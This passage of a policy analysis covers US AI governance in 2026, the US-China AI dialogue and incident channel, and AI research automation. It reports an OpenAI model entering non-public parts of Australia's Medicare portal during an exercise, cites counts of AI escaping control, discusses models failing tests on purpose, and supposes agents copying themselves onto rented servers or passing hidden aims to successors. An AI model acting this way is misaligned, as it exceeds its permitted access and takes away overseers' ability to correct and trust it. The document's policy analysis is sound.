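A developer could calculate before training whether a model would cross the compute threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not know in advance whether they meet the classified threshold, and that they had no chance to comment on the criteria, though federal standards normally allow it. The order partly solves the first problem by letting a company ask about a model under development. The company must still trust the answer, and it can't plan its models years ahead around a secret threshold.

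Biden's order required developers to give the government information, but not access to their models. Trump's order is voluntary, but developers who take part give the government access to the model itself, from which officials can learn far more than from a form. The formal rules therefore gave a developer that wanted to avoid government involvement more freedom in 2026 than in 2023, but Anthropic and OpenAI had less freedom in practice because the administration was willing to restrict particular models.

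### Why the United States can't simply offer China a secret line

China would need to know what the American threshold is before accepting it. The United States could disclose the whole test, only the passing score, or only the results for particular models, but each option would cause a different problem.

Disclosing the whole test would reveal which attacks the NSA considers dangerous and how well it can measure them. If the test includes unpatched software flaws, disclosure would also give Chinese hackers a list of flaws to exploit in foreign computers. Developers in either country could train their models on the questions or train them to fail on purpose, and the scores would soon be a poor measure of what the models can do.

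Disclosing only the score would reveal less, but it would be useless. If an American negotiator told Beijing that the limit was 60%, the Chinese side would not know whether the tasks were school exercises or attacks on power stations. China could not apply the limit to its own models or check whether the United States was applying it to American ones.

The third option would be for the NSA to test Chinese models and report only whether each was above or below the threshold. Even from these answers, a laboratory could learn roughly what the NSA considers dangerous. It could save 1,000 versions of a model during training, rank them by their scores on its own cyber tests and submit the middle one. If that version was below the threshold, the laboratory would next submit the middle version of the stronger half. Each answer would halve the number of candidates, so about ten answers would be enough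 to find the weakest version above the threshold (2^10 is 1,024). The laboratory could then study what that version can do.

China would have little reason to take part anyway. Ropes & Gray notes that developers outside the United States could face security objections at home to submitting models to an American signals intelligence agency. A Chinese company would be giving an unreleased model to the agency that spies on its government. Beijing would also have to trust the NSA's answers, although the agency could move the threshold without China knowing whenever an American model came close to it.

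America's allies have similar questions. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Anthropic let the British AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards before the framework existed. China is unlikely to get any access if even a close ally can't be sure of it.

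Secrecy is still reasonable for a domestic cyber test, and the president could declassify parts of it. The United States could also keep the NSA's test for its own use and negotiate a separate one with China. But it can't use the June order as a ready-made threshold for both countries. An exact Chinese copy of the framework would not help much either. If the framework excludes open models, as reported, the copy would exempt most of the leading Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download.

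### Licensing without published criteria

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the system "voluntary" in name only, because the action against Anthropic threatened every other developer that might refuse a request. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* made the same argument in June 2026 and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

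The worry is partly about favouritism. A company can show that officials treated it differently from a competitor only if the criteria are public. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. It also points out that Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department acted. This doesn't show that the directive was retaliation, and the center allows that the action may have been legitimate, but nobody outside the government can compare the decision with a published standard.

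The administration denies that it licenses models. When reporters described the decision on GPT-5.6 as a green light, a White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases, that testing is voluntary, and that the June order rules out mandatory licensing.

This answer is legally sound for OpenAI, which agreed to a request. It doesn't work for Anthropic, because the Commerce Department's letter imposed a licence requirement on two named models. The administration can correctly reply that this was an export control, separate from the June order, and that the order left such powers alone, but the distinction will matter little to a company whose product has just disappeared from the market.

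The critics' term also goes somewhat too far. An ordinary licensing system makes it illegal for any developer to sell or release a model without approval, and the United States has no such general rule. Just Security argues that the administration could not have created one through the June order, because it had no statute to support it. The government instead has something closer to an occasional veto, which it can use or threaten without saying in advance what would trigger it. This is less burdensome than licensing for most developers, but harder to predict for the few with the strongest models.

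### Proposals in Congress

A statute could replace this improvised veto with a defined power. The Center for American Progress describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. The center wants Congress to consider letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These protections would also cover restrictions on open models, and would apply whichever legal power the government used, so officials could not avoid them by using export controls.

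Congress would have to decide which models such a power covers. The center describes frontier models in almost the same words as the Bletchley Declaration, and acknowledges that this standard changes over time. Congress could instead set a fixed level of capability, but it would need a test that lawmakers could refer to in public.

Anthropic supports, in principle, a government power to block models. On the day it lost Fable 5, it wrote that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Politico later published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model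 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress and noted that evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The standard in Anthropic's draft would probably have prevented the June directive, because a jailbreak that reveals flaws weaker models can also find is hardly an imminent catastrophe. But the standard could also stop the government from acting on a capability threshold at all. A model that could shut down a regional power grid would exceed any reasonable threshold for danger, even if nobody had tried to use it that way. Officials would still have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and their best evidence might come from the NSA's classified test.

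## The 2026 US–China dialogue and incident channel

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They published nearly identical descriptions of both in September, but neither government has said what counts as an incident. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI and acknowledged that the two leaders had not defined them.

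### The dialogue announced in May

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters this on May 19 in answer to a question. He gave no date or agenda. He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not name any danger. Malay Mail (2026) noted that Guo was confirming earlier remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

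The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and Chinese purchases of at least $17 billion of farm products a year. The omission is weak evidence that Washington had doubts about the dialogue, since Bessent had already discussed it in public. The White House wrote the fact sheet to show what the trip had delivered for American workers, farmers and industry, and a dialogue with no date or agenda offered them little.

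### The alert proposal in New York

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on September 20, three days before Xi began a state visit to the United States. Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

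China's Commerce Ministry did not mention the proposal in its account of the meeting. Its spokesman, He Yadong, called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Officials from both countries had already held talks on AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024.

A Foreign Ministry department had led the Chinese side in Geneva. Moving AI into the trade talks put a Chinese vice premier and the US treasury secretary in charge. They can make promises that other agencies must take seriously, but neither man's office tests AI models. The talks also covered tariff cuts, so either government could withhold cooperation on AI to gain something on trade.

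Two days before the meeting, CNN reported that an AI chatbot's error had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the negotiations, retells the story. In the spring, during the US–Iran conflict, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used the chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. It produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson claimed not to know about the case.

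The talks and the agreement followed this story within eight days, but that timing is weak evidence for the commentary's suggestion that the story explains why AI received its own channel. Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue four months earlier, and other people were already pressing for safeguards. A day before CNN's report, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) described a warning from experts in an unofficial US–China dialogue. They feared that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving one government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.

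### The September texts side by side

The White House published its results from the state visit on the evening of September 25, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
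| Status | The two countries have established it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The passages match almost sentence for sentence, so officials must have worked on the wording together, as they did for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in 2024. The matching wording is much better evidence of agreement than the separate announcements in May, but it is not a signed agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI.

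Both governments call the November meeting the "next" exchange, although they had only just agreed to the dialogue. They were probably counting the talks between Bessent and He as the first. The two governments give slightly different dates, which could matter to anyone checking whether they kept the promise. Washington's "by November" can mean either before November begins or any time up to the end of the month. Sputnik's Chinese service translated it as before November, and on that reading a mid-November meeting would meet Beijing's date but miss Washington's.

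The two governments agreed to exchange views and to communicate about incidents, and neither promise depends on how capable a model is. They could discuss a weak chatbot and ignore a very dangerous model that hadn't yet caused an incident. "Incident" has no agreed definition, and the Chinese word for it, 事件, can refer to any event, harmful or not.

The military channel is separate. In Xinhua's Chinese-language list of the results, AI is the seventh of eight points, which are followed by a statement that the two militaries will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The cargo ship case would be hard to assign to either channel, because the AI made the mistake but the danger came from the soldiers about to board the ship. The published results don't assign such cases to either channel.

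### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

Both texts concern the same technology, because "SI" is the administration's name for AI and doesn't refer to a capability level. A reader who took "SI incidents" in the older sense might wrongly conclude that the channel covers no existing models.

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The eight-point Chinese list includes no such agreement, and Chinese officials have kept the old name. Days after the summit, a Chinese spokesperson still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.* (2026). When Bessent spoke about the "superintelligence" dialogue in November, Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts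 urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reported that he had described a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

This difference is harmless for now because each government can translate the other's term. It could cause trouble if American officials give SI a narrower legal meaning. The draft definition was due by November 28. If it covered only frontier models, Beijing might classify the case of the chatbot that misidentified the ship's cargo as an AI incident when Washington would not classify it as an SI incident.

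### Bessent's agenda of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue at a dinner in New York on November 10, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he also wanted a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

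China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human authority, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Shi and Liu's report on Bessent's speech also left out both, along with the alert channel, but kept his general aim of guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings.

These omissions don't mean that China rejects all three items, since it had already agreed to the channel in September. On human authority, Xi told Trump at the White House on September 24 that people must keep control of AI technology, according to Sputnik. He also wanted the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and to build on their strengths instead of guarding against each other. The last phrase sounds like a mild complaint about American technology controls, which the negotiators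 had kept out of the New York talks.

Testing before release is the item with the least Chinese support in the bilateral texts. China has proposed testing systems in its own initiatives since 2023, but it has not publicly told the United States that it will compare methods. Bessent would also have had limited material to offer because the main American test for frontier models is classified, although CAISI has published many of its methods.

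EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that isn't sensitive, though he warned that distrust could hold it back. A shared method for detecting when a model behaves differently because it is being tested would fit his description, because it would help both governments without disclosing what any particular model can do.

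### The Shenzhen meeting and "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies, APEC. Trump's support for "minimum guardrails" was a change of tone from September, when, as The Straits Times noted, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The leaders did not define the phrase, which could describe almost anything from a test before release to a promise to answer each other's calls. As a result, nobody can check whether a company or a government has stayed within the guardrails.

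Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in their report of the same title, add that he counted this among the trip's major achievements.

This is another role limit. It covers more decisions than the nuclear statement in Lima, but may require less of the people making them. In Lima the leaders wanted humans to keep "control". According to Bessent, they now want humans to be "involved", and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. People were involved throughout the cargo ship case. An analyst used the chatbot, and others believed its report and sent the aircraft. The operation would have met Bessent's description even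 if the senior analyst had never reread the report.

The word also leaves open how late in an attack a person must take part. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits some that, once activated, choose and attack targets without further human input. If activating the weapon counts as involvement, the United States would not have to change anything. If a person must approve each target, it would have to give up weapons its own rules allow, and China would face a similar choice over its more autonomous weapons.

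Bessent also gave only one government's account, in an interview, which is weaker evidence than the matching texts of September. A Chinese readout with Bessent's wording would be stronger evidence, as the matching readouts were for the Lima statement. A general Chinese reference to human control of AI would not be, because Beijing has used such language since 2023 without applying it to every military decision.

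It is also uncertain whether the Shenzhen summit counted as the November exchange the two governments had promised. On November 17, EconoTimes reported that they had not announced a separate date for the exchange. Huxiu had written in September that the exchange would take place in Shenzhen, and Bessent expected the leaders' meeting there to advance the dialogue. The governments could therefore treat the summit as the exchange, but specialists would still need their own meeting to compare test methods or agree on what to report, because two presidents with many other subjects to discuss can't do that work.

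Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In the September results, the Chinese side recorded only that each leader intends to attend the summit the other hosts. The September passages on AI set no deadline for opening the incident channel, so the governments would break no promise by leaving Miami without a definition.

### Would the Australian portal case be reportable?

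In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient or client records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of the incident until September. The prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable".

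The US–China channel did not exist in June. If it had, the United States might or might not have needed to tell China, depending on which of several plausible criteria the two governments had chosen.

| Possible criterion | Would the case qualify? |
|---|---|
| Any AI incident, in NIST's broad sense | Yes, because a model took an unintended action against someone else's system |
| A control incident, as American agencies define it | Probably, if nobody instructed the model to enter and it broke limits set by OpenAI |
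| A serious incident involving a country's own models | Arguable, because the breach was serious but the direct effects were minor |
| A serious threat to national security | Probably not, since the model entered a statistics service and no patient records are known to have leaked |
| An incident that affects the other government | No, because the system belonged to Australia |

The third criterion is closest to Bessent's description, and the fourth comes from the dispute that Huxiu describes. According to the commentary, the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious national security threat, or whether each side may set its own reporting threshold. China wanted reciprocity and did not want the United States to control the definition.

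An agreement would be easy to reach if each government could decide for itself which incidents to report. But if Beijing then heard nothing for six months, it couldn't tell whether American models had caused no serious incidents or Washington had judged them all minor. A shared list of events to report would make silence more informative. The list could include, for example, any case in which a model enters a government system without permission, regardless of the damage, which would clearly cover the Australian case.

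A very broad list would produce too many reports. According to Huxiu, the British research organisation CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026. If governments reported every case, the people on duty would receive about ten messages a day and might overlook an important one. A criterion based on the type of system entered would reduce the number without requiring officials to argue about severity each time.

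Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when a country should escalate an AI incident internationally. They propose a common framework that would let countries escalate the same kinds of incident while responding under their own laws. This would suit two governments that disagree about regulation, because they would only have to agree on when to contact each other about an incident.

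### Who would report the case, and when

Under Bessent's wording, the country whose model is involved is responsible for the alert. The United States would therefore have reported the Australian case to China, although neither government owned the system the model entered. China would have had reason to want the information, because a model that got into an Australian portal during one exercise might get into a Chinese portal during the next.

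American officials would have had reasons to hesitate. A detailed alert could have revealed a weakness in an ally's computers before the ally had fixed it, and Australia would have been angry to learn that Beijing knew first. A sensible rule would be to notify the affected country before using the channel, but Australia itself waited until September. The alert could also leave out the method of entry and give only the type of system, the developer and whether the activity had stopped.

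The US government might not have known about the incident in time to report it. The 2023 federal reporting requirement no longer applies, and California's law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. A channel between governments can't speed up the steps that come before it, and in the Australian case the slowest of those may have been inside a company.

"Promptly" therefore needs a starting point as well as a time limit. Suppose a model enters a portal on June 15, its developer notices on July 1, and the developer tells Washington on September 1. If the government has 24 hours from when it learns of an incident, an alert on September 2 meets the deadline, 79 days after the event. If the 24 hours start when the developer notices, the same alert is about two months late. The second rule would be more useful to China, but Washington could comply with it only by requiring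 companies to report quickly.

Open-weight models make the phrase "its models" ambiguous. If an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it as an agent, and the agent breaks into a bank in Singapore, China might be responsible for the alert because the developer is Chinese, but only the American company would have the logs. Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models, so this could become a common problem. If the duty to send the alert fell to the country where the operator runs the model, the responsible country would usually be closer to the evidence.

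### When an accident looks like an attack

A mistake would be more dangerous if the portal belonged to China. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a technical event could look like an attack. LaRoche cited Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of what such contacts can do.

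If the same OpenAI agent had entered a health database run by a Chinese province, Chinese defenders would have seen traffic from American computers moving through a government network. They could not have told from the traffic alone whether a company had lost control of an agent or an American intelligence agency was looking for patient records. Shutting out the intruder would have been safe in either case, but retaliating against an American network would have been disastrous if a company had simply lost control of its agent.

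An alert from the United States would help only if China believed it. The United States could explain that a company's agent was causing the traffic and that the traffic would stop at a stated time. If it then stopped on schedule, China would know that the Americans controlled it, but not that it had been an accident, because a spy agency could also stop an operation on schedule. Logs from OpenAI would be better evidence, though China could still suspect that someone had edited them.

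The timing of the alert might be the most convincing part. A spy who hasn't been caught has little reason to confess, so an alert that arrives before China notices the intrusion is more credible than an explanation afterwards. This favors a low reporting threshold when a model enters the other country's systems. If officials first spend days establishing whether the damage was serious, the other country may discover the intrusion before they report it and be less likely to believe them.

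China would also need to know what to do when it received an alert. At a minimum, it could acknowledge the message, search for the same activity and tell the Americans whether that activity had stopped. The governments could also agree to postpone retaliation while specialists compared evidence, but each would worry that the other might use a false alert to delay retaliation for a real attack. Keeping the delay short would limit this danger. In the Australian case, where China was not the victim, an acknowledgement would have been enough.

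The September texts contain none of these rules. Each government could write down how it would classify the Australian portal case and the cargo ship case, and the two could then compare answers. This would show how far apart they are without sharing any secrets. The cargo ship case would be particularly useful because no AI agent broke into anything, and the model only gave people a false report. A definition limited to agents that escape control would exclude this case, even though it came close to an armed confrontation between Americans and Chinese sailors.

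### Staffing the channel

Neither government has announced who would answer an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing models often lack political authority, while those with authority lack the skill to assess frontier models. In Washington, the relevant knowledge and powers are spread across at least nine bodies, including CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and the State Department. Bessent can raise the matter with a vice premier, but he would need other agencies to tell him what an AI agent had done.

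Huxiu notes that China had not clearly accepted responsibility for its side of the hotline, even though the United States had put Bessent in charge. He Lifeng led the AI talks in New York, but his field is economic policy. The Cyberspace Administration would be a more natural place to send a technical alert. If the recipient first had to find the right ministry, minutes or hours could pass before anyone who understood the alert began working on it.

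The two countries already have hotlines, but these have often failed in crises. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* points out that calls on the defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice. Beijing did not answer Washington's calls after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an aircraft collision near Hainan Island in 2001. China also left the defence link unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon the following year.

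These failures were partly political, so better equipment alone would not prevent another one. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' military maritime talks. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. On September 8, according to Huxiu, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation. China still attended the talks 12 days later, which is an encouraging sign for the 2026 dialogue. But the accusation concerned a commercial dispute, so China's attendance doesn't show that Beijing would answer an alert if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry.

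## Whether official texts cover AI that automates AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, train and test other AI systems. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 came close to covering it by ordering tests of whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. Neither the public text of its replacement nor his order on frontier models mentions AI that builds AI. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a different danger, AI that copies itself and competes with people for control.

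### How research automation differs from loss of control

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the early computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". According to CSET, some observers see researchers' current use of AI tools as the start of the feedback loop Good described, while others see it as more mundane help with work that people still direct.

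How much automation speeds up research depends on how much of the work people still do. If AI does 80% of a 50-week project almost instantly, people still need 10 weeks for the rest. If it does 95%, they need two and a half weeks, less than the 30 days of early access in the US order of June 2026. Real gains would be smaller, because experiments need chips and time to run however quickly an AI designs them.

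The share of AI research done by AI is hard to measure. If AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code but people choose every experiment, AI does most of the research measured by lines of code but very little of it measured by decisions.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system, and AI research can be automated without it. A model could do most of the work of building its successor while running only the experiments that staff approve, reporting the results honestly and stopping whenever it is told to. A fairly weak agent could also escape control by copying itself onto rented servers faster than its operator can delete it, even though it can't improve any model.

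The two dangers are connected, because faster research leaves less time to test each new model, and people check less of the work. An AI system that does research and has hidden aims could also build those aims into its successors. But a rule that applies only when a system disobeys does not cover an obedient one, even if it is giving one company or country a large and growing lead.

### The American test list of 2024

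In National Security Memorandum 25, the White House (2024) told the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. It named four dangers to test for: cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, malicious behaviour by the model itself, and a model's ability to "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities".

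The last item is narrow because "such capabilities" refers to the three before it. It covered a model that could build a better hacking model, but not one that could only build a better translation model. Testers would have had trouble telling the two apart, since training a model takes much the same skills whatever its purpose. A good test of this item would therefore have measured research automation in general.

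Biden's memorandum gave agencies specific tasks for testing other dangerous capabilities, but no comparable task for automated model development. It assigned classified tests of cyber threats to the NSA and of nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department, and ordered a plan for classified biological and chemical tests. It also required the AI Safety Institute to write guidance on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities.

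It also sets no threshold for passing the tests. The institute would share its findings and any suggested safeguards with the developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies. The tests were due in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

### What replaced the memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls Biden's memorandum outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerns the test list, so the repeal is weak evidence that the administration considers research automation harmless.

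Trump's new memorandum mainly covers how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. It requires them to develop standard methods for testing AI and to prioritize research on making it reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A model that automates AI research would meet this definition as long as its operators could monitor and correct it.

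Two provisions could still lead the government to look at research automation. The director of national intelligence must prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, which could include a Chinese laboratory's automated research. Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

CAISI already tests a skill related to automating AI research. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March presentation, lists automated evaluations of general capabilities in software among the centre's work. Writing software is a large part of AI research, but a model that scores well may still be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment or work out why one failed.

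The Washington think tank IFP wants CAISI to go further and write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid capability improvement. In the same proposals on automated AI research, it asks Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current $10 million. Congress may not act soon, as Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described it in mid-September as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

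### The Chinese passages on losing control

The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, lists "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" as an ethical risk. It says AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans.

Self-replication is the closest of these to research automation, but a copy is no more capable than the original. Version 1.0's list of risks doesn't include a system that designs a better successor. It does include the risk that a security flaw in a foundation model can spread to the models human developers build from it.

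The countermeasures are modest for a danger of this size. For ethical risks, TC260 recommended filtering training data, checking outputs, and equipping AI systems in key sectors with emergency controls. The sectors it named include government, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health, but they don't clearly include company research laboratories.

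In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 warned that sudden "leaps" in intelligence, beyond what people expect, can't be ruled out (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It said AI might then acquire resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". The warning doesn't name a cause for such a leap. Automated research could produce one, as could human researchers, so a Chinese regulator could cite the warning as a reason to watch for automated research.

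TC260 also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an addendum that calls for ultimate human control. Jiang quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory as calling the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

In version 2.0, TC260 also uses "loss of control" to mean losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might obtain through AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, considers this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. American officials who hear a Chinese counterpart mention loss of control should therefore ask whether the concern is AI escaping its operators or dangerous knowledge spreading. According to Carnegie, version 2.0 also raises ethical risks from AI in sensitive scientific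 fields, but its examples are biology and genetics rather than AI research.

### The call to slow down in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his main argument, which is that gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment research. A government would need to define "critical levels" before it could act on this. Research automation is an obvious candidate for one such level, because it affects how quickly models reach all the others.

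Amodei said that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). To hold China back, he asked Washington not to sell it powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

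Trump rejected a slowdown the next day, telling reporters at his Doonbeg resort in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the campaign a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*) and said the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*).

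Trump had dinner with Amodei on September 27 and still opposed a slowdown afterwards. Trump argued that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*). This is a reasonable objection to a slowdown by American companies alone. It is weaker against a slowdown that China also joined, though Trump could reply that nobody has shown how to verify China's compliance.

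The Chinese government responded on September 14, when a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the essay. Guo called for all parties to work together on AI and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Castillo and Chan. This was not a clear refusal to slow down, because Amodei had combined pacing with chip controls and Guo may have been objecting only to the controls. Stan attributes a reaction to China's Commerce Ministry instead, but Castillo and Chan report only the Foreign Ministry's, so Guo's statement is the safer guide to the official position.

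Chinese state media were more hostile. The *Global Times* dismissed the essay in an editorial the day before Guo spoke, and Hsiao reports that state media called the proposal an American containment strategy. Such editorials can reflect official thinking, but they don't commit the government to anything. Less than two weeks later, the two governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel.

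### A research model that stays inside the laboratory

To see how the existing rules would treat research automation, suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses it only inside its own laboratory. The model follows instructions and does most of the developer's research.

Biden's compute threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered this model, which took half that to train. California's law uses the same threshold and doesn't cover it either. Biden's order might still have required the developer to report its hardware. A cluster just large enough to need reporting could train the model in about 19 days at 30% of its top speed, so the developer might well own one. Officials would have learned from a report on the cluster that the company could train large models, but not that one of those models was doing the company's research.

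The 2023 order also required reports on planned training. If the model designed a successor that needed 2 × 10^26 operations, the developer would have had to report the successor, but only after the model had done the research behind it.

The order's count toward the threshold also left out the computation needed to run the model. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, it performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. Ten thousand copies, each producing 50 tokens a second, would perform 10^18 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^25 in a year. That is more than half the computation used to train the model.

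The American cyber test of 2026 might rate a model that can do most AI research as dangerous, but for its hacking ability. Such a model writes excellent code and would probably be good at finding security flaws, so it might exceed the test's secret threshold. It might fall short, however, if the developer had left material on hacking out of its training.

The developer could avoid the question. The framework is voluntary, and the early-access period depends on a planned release, and this developer doesn't plan one. The White House applied the order's bar on mandatory licensing to developing a model as well as to releasing one. The Commerce Department might try the export controls it used in June, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

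Chinese assessors could grade the model very differently. The model's level of intelligence is very high, but only the company's staff use it, and no hospital or power grid depends on it. Under the draft standard, the most serious risk sets the overall level. An assessor considering only the model's direct effects might choose level 2. Another who took the warning about "leaps" seriously might include the chance that a successor escapes human control, and choose level 5.

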